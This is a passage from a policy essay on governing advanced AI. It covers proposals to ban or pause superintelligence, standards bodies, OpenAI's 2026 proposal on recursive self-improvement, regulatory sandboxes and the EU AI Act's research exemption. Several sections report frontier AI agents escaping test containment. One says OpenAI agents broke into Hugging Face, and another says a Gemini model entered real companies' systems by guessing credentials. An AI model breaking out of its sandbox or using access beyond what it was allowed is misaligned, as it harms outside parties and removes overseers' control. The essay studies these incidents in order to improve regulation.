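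Some supporters of a ban would lift it once certain conditions are met. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. This is closer to Goertzel's delay than to permanent relinquishment. The signatories included leading AI scientists, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the retired admiral Mike Mullen, which suggests that a ban could win support across party lines. But the statement is very short and does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, or what evidence could produce one while development is illegal.

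Aguirre's version is also narrower than Joy's. His prohibition would mainly cover runaway progress towards superintelligence, and strong institutions would manage existing general-purpose systems. People could keep using AI for medicine or education.

### The case against prohibition

Amodei has argued both that a pause is impossible and that it would be very harmful. In a 2025 interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that America's adversaries would not stop and that even his modest proposals had drawn opposition from interests backed by trillions of dollars of capital. In his September essay he wrote that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

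His claim of impossibility is now harder to defend when applied to slowing down. The blogger manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, quotes Anthropic as writing in June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. The blogger found this convenient for a company whose revenue would continue during a pause. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Political limits can evidently shift within a year or so, though welcoming a slowdown is far easier than accepting a ban that rivals might evade.

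Stopping or slowing AI development could delay large benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A rough calculation can weigh such losses against the risk of human extinction. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If advanced AI would end those deaths and a ban delayed this by one year, the ban would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 800, or 0.125 percentage points, to prevent more deaths than it caused, counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by more than 1.25 points.

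Anyone who puts the risk at 10% would therefore accept a one-year delay that removed only an eightieth of it, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would reject the same delay even if it removed the risk entirely. The estimate leaves out other diseases and economic growth, which would weaken the case for delay, and future generations, which would greatly strengthen it. It also assumes that delay makes the world safer. If only the more careful developers stopped, the risk might rise while patients still had to wait.

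The medical argument is weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone, because less capable systems could continue to search for drugs. Clinical trials also take years, and where they are the bottleneck, slowing AI development would delay cures by less than it delayed new models. But if curing the hardest diseases requires superintelligence, a ban would postpone those cures for as long as it lasted.

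### A model that speeds up medicine and AI research

Suppose a company has trained a model that halves both the time needed to find a promising drug and the time needed to develop the next AI model. Both gains come from the same skills in reading papers, writing code and planning experiments, so the company cannot easily remove one and keep the other.

Under broad relinquishment, the company should never have trained the model and would now have to delete it. Kurzweil's narrow version would allow drug research but forbid using the model to build stronger AI. The company could enforce that restriction only if the model ran on its own servers, where staff could monitor its use. It could not control copies that customers had downloaded. A ban on superintelligence might not apply to this model, which is not superintelligent, unless the law also covered research that leads to superintelligence.

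Goertzel's Nanny would have instructions to end disease and block threatening technologies. It would presumably run the drug research itself and suppress the rest. Without a Nanny, delay would mean withholding the model until people could reliably supervise it.

Someone following Bostrom would give medical laboratories early access to the model and AI developers late access, except for safety research. The power to decide what counts as safety research would then be valuable and contested. Under safeguards like those Amodei proposed in June, examiners would test the model before release for its ability to automate AI research. The company could sell it if the results were acceptable, perhaps with limits on some uses.

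However, the company can use the model in its own research without ever releasing it, and its competitors may be doing the same with theirs. If a regulator blocked the release but allowed internal use, patients would lose the drugs and the company would still build its next model in half the time.

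## Technical standards and the bodies that write them

Without an agreed test, two examiners may reach opposite verdicts on whether a model can automate AI research. Technical standards can supply such tests, along with shared definitions and procedures. No existing standard specifically addresses the singularity, according to *What Is the AI Singularity?*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), but several cover AI risk management.

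Some writers use "standard" more loosely. *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance*, for example, proposes three goals and nine subgoals, modelled on the United Nations' development goals, for judging whether governments are ready for transformative AI. A company could not test a product against these goals.

### How an international committee writes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, in 1987. JTC 1 has published some 3,000 standards, including the JPEG image format (Cihon, *Standards for AI Governance*, 2019). Its AI subcommittee, SC 42, dates from 2017; another subcommittee, SC 43, deals with brain–computer interfaces.

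The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States, and each has one vote. Experts from companies, universities and government agencies do the drafting. A typical standard goes through these steps:

1. A member proposes a new standard. Work begins if two thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and at least five of them promise to supply experts.
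2. A working group of those experts writes a draft.
3. The national bodies comment on a committee draft, and the group revises it until it has dealt with the serious objections.
4. All ISO and IEC members can vote on a draft international standard over twelve weeks. It passes if at least two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
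5. The members vote yes or no on a final draft over eight weeks. They can skip this vote if the previous one led to no technical changes.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard, and members review it within five years.

The limit on opposing votes lets a minority block a draft. Suppose 30 participating countries vote on a draft and nobody else does. If 22 are in favour and eight against, the draft has 73% support, more than the two thirds it needs. It still fails, because the eight opponents make up 27% of the votes, which exceeds the limit.

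The usual voting and comment periods add up to about nine months, excluding writing time. ISO says the whole process takes around three years.

### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

A voluntary standard often gains force when customers write it into procurement contracts. For example, a hospital might buy diagnostic software only from companies that follow a certain standard.

Certification works through reputation as well as contracts. An outside auditor checks a company against the standard and issues a certificate, which the company shows to customers and regulators. ISO's information-security standard spread this way. Cihon counts nearly 40,000 certificates across 159 countries in 2017 and reports that Alibaba, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had adopted ISO standards for data security.

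Governments can also refer to a standard in law. Members of the World Trade Organization must generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a voluntary standard can become part of the law in many countries. Treaties sometimes refer to standards too. For example, the main treaty on safety at sea refers to ISO product standards.

### The EU's harmonised standards

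The EU has a particularly strong version of this legal route. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, to write a standard that supports a law. Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it is a *harmonised standard*, and a company that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*. Regulators must then assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A company may still comply in another way, but it then has to show that it meets the requirements.

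The standards for the AI Act are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a revised one of August 2025. By late October 2026, about 18 months after the original deadline, the Commission had listed only one standard and the rest were still under development. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules.

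The existing standard, EN 18286, describes a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC sent a draft to their national members in October 2025, and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The presumption of conformity could not apply until the Commission listed the standard, which it did on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

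EN 18286 mostly concerns how a company organises its work. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a guide from the British standards body, links it to Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A company that follows it therefore gets no presumption that its software is accurate or secure. (British companies can use it as a national standard even though the country has left the EU, because BSI is still a member of CEN.)

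By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, the kind most likely to contribute to an intelligence explosion. It points developers to its code of practice instead. European Parliament Research notes that the code cannot provide a presumption of conformity.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, doubts that postponing the high-risk rules solved much, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". But the committees did need more time, and companies would have found it hard to prepare for rules whose technical details did not exist. Raposo's criticism will be much harder to answer if the remaining standards are still missing when the first of those rules begin in December 2027.

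### ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and IEEE's ethics standards

Companies that want guidance now mostly use more general documents. The best known are SC 42's ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a family of ethics standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

| Document | What a company has to do | Who checks | Limit on risk |
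|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Run a management system: set policies, assess risks and effects on people, treat the risks, audit itself and improve | Certification bodies, if the company wants a certificate | The company sets its own |
| NIST framework (2023) | Nothing compulsory; it suggests outcomes under the headings govern, map, measure and manage | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Advises stopping when risk is unacceptable, but leaves the company to define that |
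| IEEE 7000 (2021) | Find out what the people affected by a system value, and turn those values into design requirements | The company or an assessor | None |
| IEEE 7001 (2021) | Say how transparent a system is to groups such as users and accident investigators, on a scale from 0 to 5 | The company or an assessor | None; it covers transparency only |

All of these standards except IEEE 7001 are mainly about how a company reaches its decisions. IEEE 7001 comes closest to testing the product, because two assessors can score the same robot's transparency and compare their results. However, even a perfect transparency score does not show that a system is safe.

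A management standard can fall far short of guaranteeing safety. Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to choose how to treat the risks it has identified, write a treatment plan, and have designated managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. The clause sets no maximum for that risk.

Suppose a company finds that its model gives usable help with breaking into hospital networks in one of every 50 attempts. The company's own criteria allow anything below one in 20. It adds a filter anyway, which brings the rate down to one in 100, and a manager signs the plan. An auditor who finds the assessment, the plan and the signature can conclude that the company has met the clause, even though criminals who made a million attempts would still get usable help about 10,000 times.

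The clause is still useful. It required the company to look for the danger and a named manager to accept it in writing, which would matter a great deal to a court or regulator afterwards. The NIST framework goes further by advising companies to halt development safely when catastrophic risks are present, but it is voluntary. To guarantee safety, a standard would need a maximum failure rate and a reliable way to measure it, and neither yet exists for the most serious AI risks.

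### Cihon's case for international standards

Peter Cihon, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2019 that standards could help coordinate AI research as well as AI products. He feared that countries would compete for AI companies by offering incentives and lax rules, which could cause harms ranging from biased software to threats to human survival. He saw no need to wait for a new institution, because international standards bodies already had worldwide reach and long experience settling disagreements among experts.

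Cihon thought standards could help by spreading safe methods and making development more efficient. He also expected them to build trust. If a laboratory publicly commits to a standard for reviewing risky experiments, its rivals learn something about its safety practices without seeing its algorithms. Early agreement on definitions and measurements can also make stricter commitments easier to reach later. His precedent is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, a loose framework that led to the enforceable Montreal Protocol.

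Greater efficiency could speed up the race. Cihon recognises this and relies on safety standards, and the trust they create, to compensate. This works only if developers adopt the safety standards as readily as the ones that save them money, which his own analysis makes doubtful.

He distinguishes between *network standards* and *enforced standards*. A network standard such as Wi-Fi needs little policing, because every manufacturer gains by using the same system. An enforced standard deals with harm that companies impose on others. A factory that ignores a pollution standard saves money while its neighbours breathe the smoke, so somebody has to reward compliance or punish violations.

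Standards for safe AI research fall into the second group. They also lack the pressure that customers create by refusing to buy uncertified products, because laboratory experiments have no customers. Cihon therefore thought safety standards for basic research were unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by AI researchers. An AI system designing its own successor is an extreme case of research that no outsider buys or sees.

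Cihon's best evidence that companies will pay to limit harm is ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. By 2017 companies held over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although certifying one site could cost more than $100,000. Cihon concedes that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems. The comparison also overstates how willing companies would be to adopt AI standards, because ISO 14001 does not require a manufacturer to let its competitors get ahead. A rule that made an AI laboratory pause its most promising research might cost it far more than an audit.

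Cihon was writing about systems well short of human-level general intelligence, so his argument supports standards more strongly as early preparation than as a way to control a superintelligence. He also complained that leading AI laboratories were noticeably absent from the standards committees. Seven years later, one of those laboratories wanted to start its own international standards effort.

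### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* on 21 September 2026, two days before Altman was due to address the UN Security Council. The proposal calls on the United States to lead the development of global standards for frontier models, and deals largely with recursive self-improvement (RSI). OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous RSI was not happening yet and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely".

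OpenAI feared that careless recursive self-improvement (RSI) could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understood. It described the Hugging Face break-in as a preview of such risks, though not a direct result of RSI.

The work would run through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and through national industry bodies. It would build on the network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. OpenAI wanted the institutes to consult independent experts, academics and developers of both open and closed models, and to avoid favouring any company, country or business model.

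The standards could cover three areas:

- **Progress towards RSI.** Companies would measure advances relevant to RSI and how much research AI systems carry out autonomously inside the company.
- **Human oversight.** The standards would specify which automated research processes should trigger immediate review by a person.
- **Incidents.** Developers would classify, track and report incidents using common severity levels. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, that this would include incidents during testing as well as after release.

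Including tests matters because the Hugging Face break-in began during one. It also shows why severity levels would be hard to agree on. The break-in was a serious loss of control, but it did so little damage that a scale based on damage alone would have ranked it below many ordinary data breaches.

Deciding when to require human review involves a similar choice. A company could adopt a simple rule that requires review whenever an agent changes the training procedure for the next model. But agents might make thousands of such changes a day, and reviewers would soon approve them without reading them. A rule limited to large changes would need a definition of "large", and could miss small changes that add up. OpenAI identifies this problem in its proposal but does not resolve it.

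OpenAI said that these standards would "not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Governments would decide whether and how to include them in their own law. The company compared this with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority.

That is true of the standards when they are published, but it may not stay true. A legislature could require developers to report their RSI measurements, and later forbid research above a certain score. The EU has based much more regulation than that on voluntary documents. Opponents of licensing therefore have reason to care about the technical details, and supporters should want the measurements to exist.

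OpenAI's other documents consider stronger measures. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a plan for American law that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models but would not let it approve or block their release. In another policy statement, OpenAI promises to seek compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". OpenAI's follow-up on 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, offers a starting point for shared safety standards. One possible measure is reportedly perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

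### Slow committees and immature tests

The most obvious objection to relying on standards is that they take a long time to write. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed cutting the average time for setting a European standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). EN 18286 took about three years and five months from request to listing, which was late for the AI Act but faster than the proposed four-year average.

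Standards bodies can shorten the process. They need consensus, not unanimity, and Cihon finds that small compromises are often enough to reach it. He also suggests that experts write some standards independently and then transfer them to an international body under its existing procedures. JTC 1 can put such a finished document straight to the draft vote. OpenAI's plan to work through the safety institutes would avoid the ISO timetable, at least at first.

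The Commission can also write *common specifications* as a back-up when standards are not ready. Its October proposal would clarify when it may use them and let companies rely on interim versions. These shortcuts give up some of the broad agreement that makes a standard credible, but a timely standard with narrower support may be more useful than a widely agreed one that arrives several years after the technology has changed.

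Faster procedures do not help if nobody knows what to measure. If AI agents ran 900 of a laboratory's 1,000 experiments in a week and people designed the other 100, the research would be 90% automated by number of experiments. But if the 100 human experiments produced most of the useful ideas, 30% might be a better estimate. A company could also raise or lower its figure by splitting one large experiment into many small ones. Committees that chose a measure now might lock in a bad one, and developers would then try to improve their scores on it.

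Some standards depend less on mature science. Before anyone has a good measure of recursive self-improvement, developers can agree on what counts as an incident, whom to tell and how soon. Committees could also publish tests they are unsure of and set an early date to review them. Cihon thinks expert committees are good at deciding which research is mature enough to standardise.

Waiting for better science carries its own risk, because officials may judge models anyway. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary on the US government's nominally voluntary testing programme of June 2026, argues that the programme had become licensing in practice. It reports that the government first revoked public access to one of Anthropic's models and then apparently had OpenAI limit one of its own to a few companies. It also reports that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer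 had to do to satisfy the government. Even an imperfect published test would have given the companies something to prepare for and dispute.

### Who writes the standards

The people with the most detailed knowledge of frontier models work for the companies that build them, and those companies can afford to send staff to years of meetings. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in response to a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the group pointed out that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish participants' names or meeting minutes, and accused the Commission of failing to ensure a balance of interests.

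The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. But one consumer group's presence does not show that participation was balanced, and outsiders cannot judge this without knowing who else took part. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing participants' names and employers, along with minutes, would be a cheap remedy, and publicly funding independent experts would cost more.

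A similar dispute has begun in North America. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea. He wanted an organisation with substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to test the most powerful models before release. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to his larger competitors writing them.

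Gomez has a commercial interest too, but the danger he describes is real. A $20 million testing requirement is a small expense for the largest developers but might exclude a smaller one. The proposed model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. A government agency supervises it, and most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join. An AI body with neither feature could set rules that favour its founders and would have little power over a developer that stayed out.

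Rivalry between states is harder to manage through committee rules. Cihon warned in 2019 that AI standards might become as contentious as those for telecommunications, since both China and the United States had made them a priority. OpenAI wants the United States to lead, and argues elsewhere that the federal government has classified intelligence and secure computing facilities that no private company can replicate. OpenAI's list of institutes to build on omits China, although China has some of the strongest AI developers outside the United States. Chinese officials may see little reason to adopt a standard written in Washington.

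SC 42 is more neutral, because China and the United States both belong to it and have one vote each. The two governments also have a practical reason to share some definitions. The weekend before OpenAI published its proposal, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Such notices would be of little use if the two countries disagreed about which incidents were serious.

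A common severity scale is close to what Cihon calls a network standard, since China and the United States both gain from using the same terms. They could therefore agree on one fairly soon. Honest reporting is not a network standard, because a government might prefer to hide an embarrassing failure or a military project. Triggers for human review are even harder to agree on, since a laboratory that ignored them could move faster than one that complied. An agreement on research practices would therefore need some way for each country to check what happens inside the other's laboratories.

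## Regulatory sandboxes

Legislators and standards committees often have to write rules for products that few people have used. A regulatory sandbox can give them some evidence by letting a firm try a product under adjusted rules. The regulator can then use the results to decide what to require of the firm and perhaps of the whole industry. The adjustment to the rules may be large, such as suspending a licensing requirement, or little more than advice and a promise not to impose fines.

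Regulatory sandboxes differ from several arrangements with similar names or purposes. A regulatory sandbox changes what a company may lawfully do, whereas engineers use "sandbox" to mean an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July. A *testbed* is a facility for trying out technology, such as a closed track for driverless cars, and using one does not change anyone's legal duties. A *waiver* excuses a firm from a rule but does not have to include a test plan, a supervisor or a final report.

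*Real-world testing* means trying a product in ordinary conditions, inside or outside a regulatory sandbox. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the EU's AI Act, includes the conditions for testing high-risk systems outside a sandbox. A firm must send a plan to the national authority, and in most cases the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. The test can last up to six months, or up to a year if the firm explains why it needs longer. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

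### A hospital tool in an EU sandbox

Suppose a small company has built software that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The company applies to its national sandbox, which is free for small firms, and should get an answer within three months. The company and the authority then agree on a plan. Two hospitals will use the software for six months while nurses continue their usual checks, and the company will pause the trial if the software misses more than 10% of sepsis cases.

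The AI Act keeps most of its requirements in place during the trial but reduces the penalties for breaking them. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it will not face administrative fines for infringing the Act, but it remains liable for any harm to patients. Because disease detection serves the public interest, the company may also train the software on old patient records that hospitals collected for other purposes, if anonymous or synthetic data would not be good enough. It must keep those records in an isolated computing environment.

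After three months, the software has missed 12 of 80 cases, or 15%, and the company pauses the trial. It finds that one hospital records blood pressure in a different format, corrects the error and resumes. If the company had found no effective remedy, the authority could have suspended or permanently ended the trial. In the remaining months, the software misses 6 of 90 cases.

The authority then writes an exit report on what the company did and what both sides learned. Assessors must take the report "positively into account" when they check whether the product complies with the Act, which should speed up approval. But an assessor could still reject the software if they judged that two hospitals were too few.

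### The British scheme and its effect on funding

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, announced the first regulatory sandbox in 2015 and admitted its first group of firms in November 2016. The FCA looked for firms that needed its help and had genuine innovations that would benefit consumers. Each firm got a case officer, tested its product on a limited set of customers for six months, submitted a final report and could then apply for permanent authorisation. More than 50 countries have since set up sandboxes.

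The best-known evidence on whether sandboxes work is *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020). By July 2019, 375 firms had applied to the FCA's scheme and 118 had been accepted, in five groups. The researchers compared firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. A comparison with rejected firms would have been misleading, since the FCA presumably picked the more promising applicants, and it does not publish the names of those it rejected.

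In the two years after entering a sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital (some $700,000) than firms still waiting to enter, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The increase in capital was almost the same when sandbox firms were compared with similar firms that never entered. In that second comparison, 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, against 60% of the others, and the sandbox firms also patented more.

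The effect was larger for small and young firms, and for investors who were abroad or had not backed the firm before. Investors know least about a firm in these cases, so the sandbox probably helped by reassuring them. The effect was strongest within the first year, which suggests that investors responded to a firm's admission and were not just getting to know it over time. But firms did not enter at random. A firm might have joined just as its product improved, or put off raising money until it got in, and either would exaggerate the sandbox's effect.

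The study did not measure safety. Cornelli and colleagues considered it too early to evaluate the effects on consumers, and capital, survival and patents are poor measures of safety. A lender could do well on all three while selling loans that its customers could not repay. To measure safety, researchers would have to compare losses, complaints and accidents among customers of sandbox firms and of similar firms outside the sandbox, both during and after the trials. The reassurance that attracts investors might also harm customers if they mistake admission to a sandbox for proof that a product is safe.

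### AI sandboxes in Europe and the United States

Governments have adapted the idea to AI in different ways, and the schemes vary most in how much law they set aside.

| Scheme | What changes for the firm | Duration | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU national sandboxes | Supervised testing, advice and protection from fines | Depends on the project | Deadline for member states moved to August 2027 |
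| UK AI Growth Lab | Temporary changes to particular regulations | Limited, but not yet fixed | Government opened a consultation in October 2025 |
| UK AI Airlock | Help in working out what evidence a medical product needs | Set for each round | First round began in 2024, second in 2025 |
| Utah | Negotiated relief from state rules | 12 months, with one possible extension | Law took effect in May 2024 |
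| Texas | Waivers of some state rules | Up to 36 months | Law took effect in January 2026 |
| US SANDBOX Act | Waivers of federal rules | Two years, renewable up to ten | Senator Ted Cruz introduced the bill in September 2025 |

The EU has the most detailed rules but has been slow to apply them. The AI Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites figures from the European Parliament's research service showing that only Spain had one running in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans. Spain's sandbox had hosted 12 high-risk systems. As of July 2026, the Commission had not adopted the detailed rules that were meant to make national schemes consistent.

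The AI Omnibus gave member states another year to open their sandboxes. It also extended priority access beyond start-ups and small firms to companies with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The new deadline falls four months before the first high-risk rules begin. An authority can take three months to answer an application, so if a sandbox opens on the last permitted day, a firm that applies that day may have only a month for testing before it has to comply.

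EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) objects that the Act itself is a space for perpetual experimentation, which makes the regulatory environment less stable. National authorities must report each year on what they have learned from their sandboxes, including any changes the Act may need. Firms may dislike that uncertainty, but the alternative is to keep rules that trials have shown don't work. Frequent postponements have already made the Act less predictable than any sandbox report is likely to make it.

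The British medicines regulator's AI Airlock leaves medical-device law as it is and helps developers work out how to comply, for example how to test a tool that summarises scans and sometimes invents findings. The British government's proposed AI Growth Lab would go further and temporarily change regulations that hold back AI in areas such as health care, planning and transport. The consultation proposed firm limits, including no relaxation of safety rules or fundamental rights. It left open whether a central body or the existing regulators should run the scheme.

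Utah's scheme is useful because it can relax supervision in stages. In January 2026, the state announced an agreement that let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for common medicines. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could handle that class alone. This is a sensible precaution, but it could miss a low rate of dangerous errors. Even if doctors found none in 250 independent cases, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 errors in every 100,000 renewals. A system with that rate would get through 250 cases without a dangerous error about one time in twenty.

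Texas allows longer trials and bars its attorney general from prosecuting participants for breaking rules that the state has waived. Participants must report quarterly, and the state cannot waive the core prohibitions of its AI law, such as the ban on developing AI to encourage self-harm.

Cruz's bill would give the White House science office a central role in granting waivers from federal regulations. Companies would have to describe the risks, explain how they would reduce them and report harmful incidents within 72 hours. The reporting duty is a real safeguard, but a waiver that can last ten years is hard to call a trial, because competitors and customers would have adapted to the relaxed rule long before the waiver ended. The sandbox would then have caused the entrenchment problem that Collingridge described. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends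 in early January 2027.

### Sandboxes that cross borders

A firm that completes a trial in one country may have to repeat it in the next. To address this, the AI Act requires the Commission to ensure that participation in any member state's sandbox has the same legal effects throughout the EU. National authorities may also set up joint sandboxes. Under mutual recognition, firms could apply to the most lenient authority and use its exit report everywhere, so the tests need common minimum conditions.

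The July amendments allow for a sandbox at EU level, run by the Commission's AI Office. The Future of Privacy Forum says it is for systems based on general-purpose models and describes it as a requirement, but in the European Parliament's summary, the Office "may" establish one.

Experience in finance suggests that cross-border trials are hard to arrange. The FCA and other regulators launched the Global Financial Innovation Network in 2019 and invited firms to test products in several countries at once. The regulators chose eight of the 44 applicants to the pilot to develop test plans, and each firm still had to meet every participating country's conditions.

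Those schemes aim to save firms from duplicated work. For the most capable AI models, a cross-border scheme would also have to protect countries that never agreed to the trial. An agent being tested in California can break into a server in Paris, and an agreement between California's regulator and the developer would give France no say. Participating governments could require advance notice of dangerous tests and a contact point for stopping them, though developers might reasonably worry that this would reveal unreleased capabilities to a foreign state.

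### Frontier models and the limits of a trial

The sepsis trial is acceptable because its risks are small and local. A missed case could permanently harm a patient, so nurses continue their usual checks, but the software cannot spread to other hospitals. Staff can ignore a false warning, and the software stops affecting anyone when the trial ends. A sandbox depends on its risks being contained and reversible, and on the trial having a clear end.

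Frontier models have already broken containment at several companies. Besides the OpenAI incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during the summer. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model found information online and guessed credentials that it took to be within the scope of the test. An agent can therefore cause an incident without trying to escape if its instructions and its technical restrictions set different boundaries.

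Containment gets harder as the number of agents grows. If each of the roughly 10,000 agents in OpenAI's July test had had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one would escape would have been about 63%. Agents that share a model and exchange messages are not independent. For the same individual risk, this makes it less likely that at least one will escape, but more likely that many will escape together.

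Only some of the resulting harm is reversible. A company can replace stolen passwords and rebuild a damaged server, but it cannot recall private data that an agent has published, and nobody could reliably delete every copy of a dangerous model that had spread across the internet. The people at risk also differ from ordinary trial participants. Hugging Face's customers had not consented to OpenAI's test and could not withdraw from it.

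The effects of a trial may outlast it. Suppose a regulator lets a laboratory use a model for AI research for six months, and the model helps design a more capable successor. The regulator can withdraw permission on the last day, but the successor and the methods behind it will still exist. A time limit therefore does little to guard against recursive self-improvement unless the regulator also controls what the laboratory may do with the results.

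A conventional sandbox therefore suits products built on frontier models, such as an assistant that drafts hospital letters, much better than tests of a frontier model's most dangerous abilities. The funding evidence also matters little for the leading developers, which can attract investors without a regulator's endorsement. A useful scheme for dangerous tests would add conditions, whereas other sandboxes relax them. Outside engineers could check that the test environment is isolated before a test begins, and the developer could use dummy targets on a network with no physical connection to the internet.

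These precautions could make a test underestimate the danger, because a model that can attack only dummy systems may behave differently from one facing real defences. Developers and regulators may have to accept that uncertainty for the most capable models, because a model that escaped during a realistic test would cause the kind of accident the test was meant to prevent. The protection from fines also needs rethinking. It encourages a small hospital supplier to be open with its regulator, but it could weaken a large laboratory's incentive to invest in containment.

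### The EU inquiry and the research exemption

The European Commission is now asking how developers contain their models, although the law may not let it regulate the tests themselves. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

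Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but she did not name the companies. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She described the requests to the Commission's scientific panel on AI on 9 October, at a special meeting on loss of control, recursive self-improvement and how well people can monitor models, according to the European Commission. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal proceedings that month.

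The companies' defence will probably be Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or enters service. On a plain reading, this covers a laboratory testing an unreleased model. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release, according to a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

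Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches another company's servers has plainly entered the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which fits an accidental escape poorly.

The Commission could also rely on the models a company has already released. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and poor containment may show that a company is failing to do so. This argument is strongest when a released model takes part in the incident and weaker for a separate research prototype. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

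The remaining reply is that a model can enter service without leaving the company. Apollo Research interprets Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external. Training and early experiments would be exempt, but a model that staff routinely use to write the company's software might not be. Andrš likewise argues that the Act may still cover models never released to the public, and considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement, which often happens through internal deployment.

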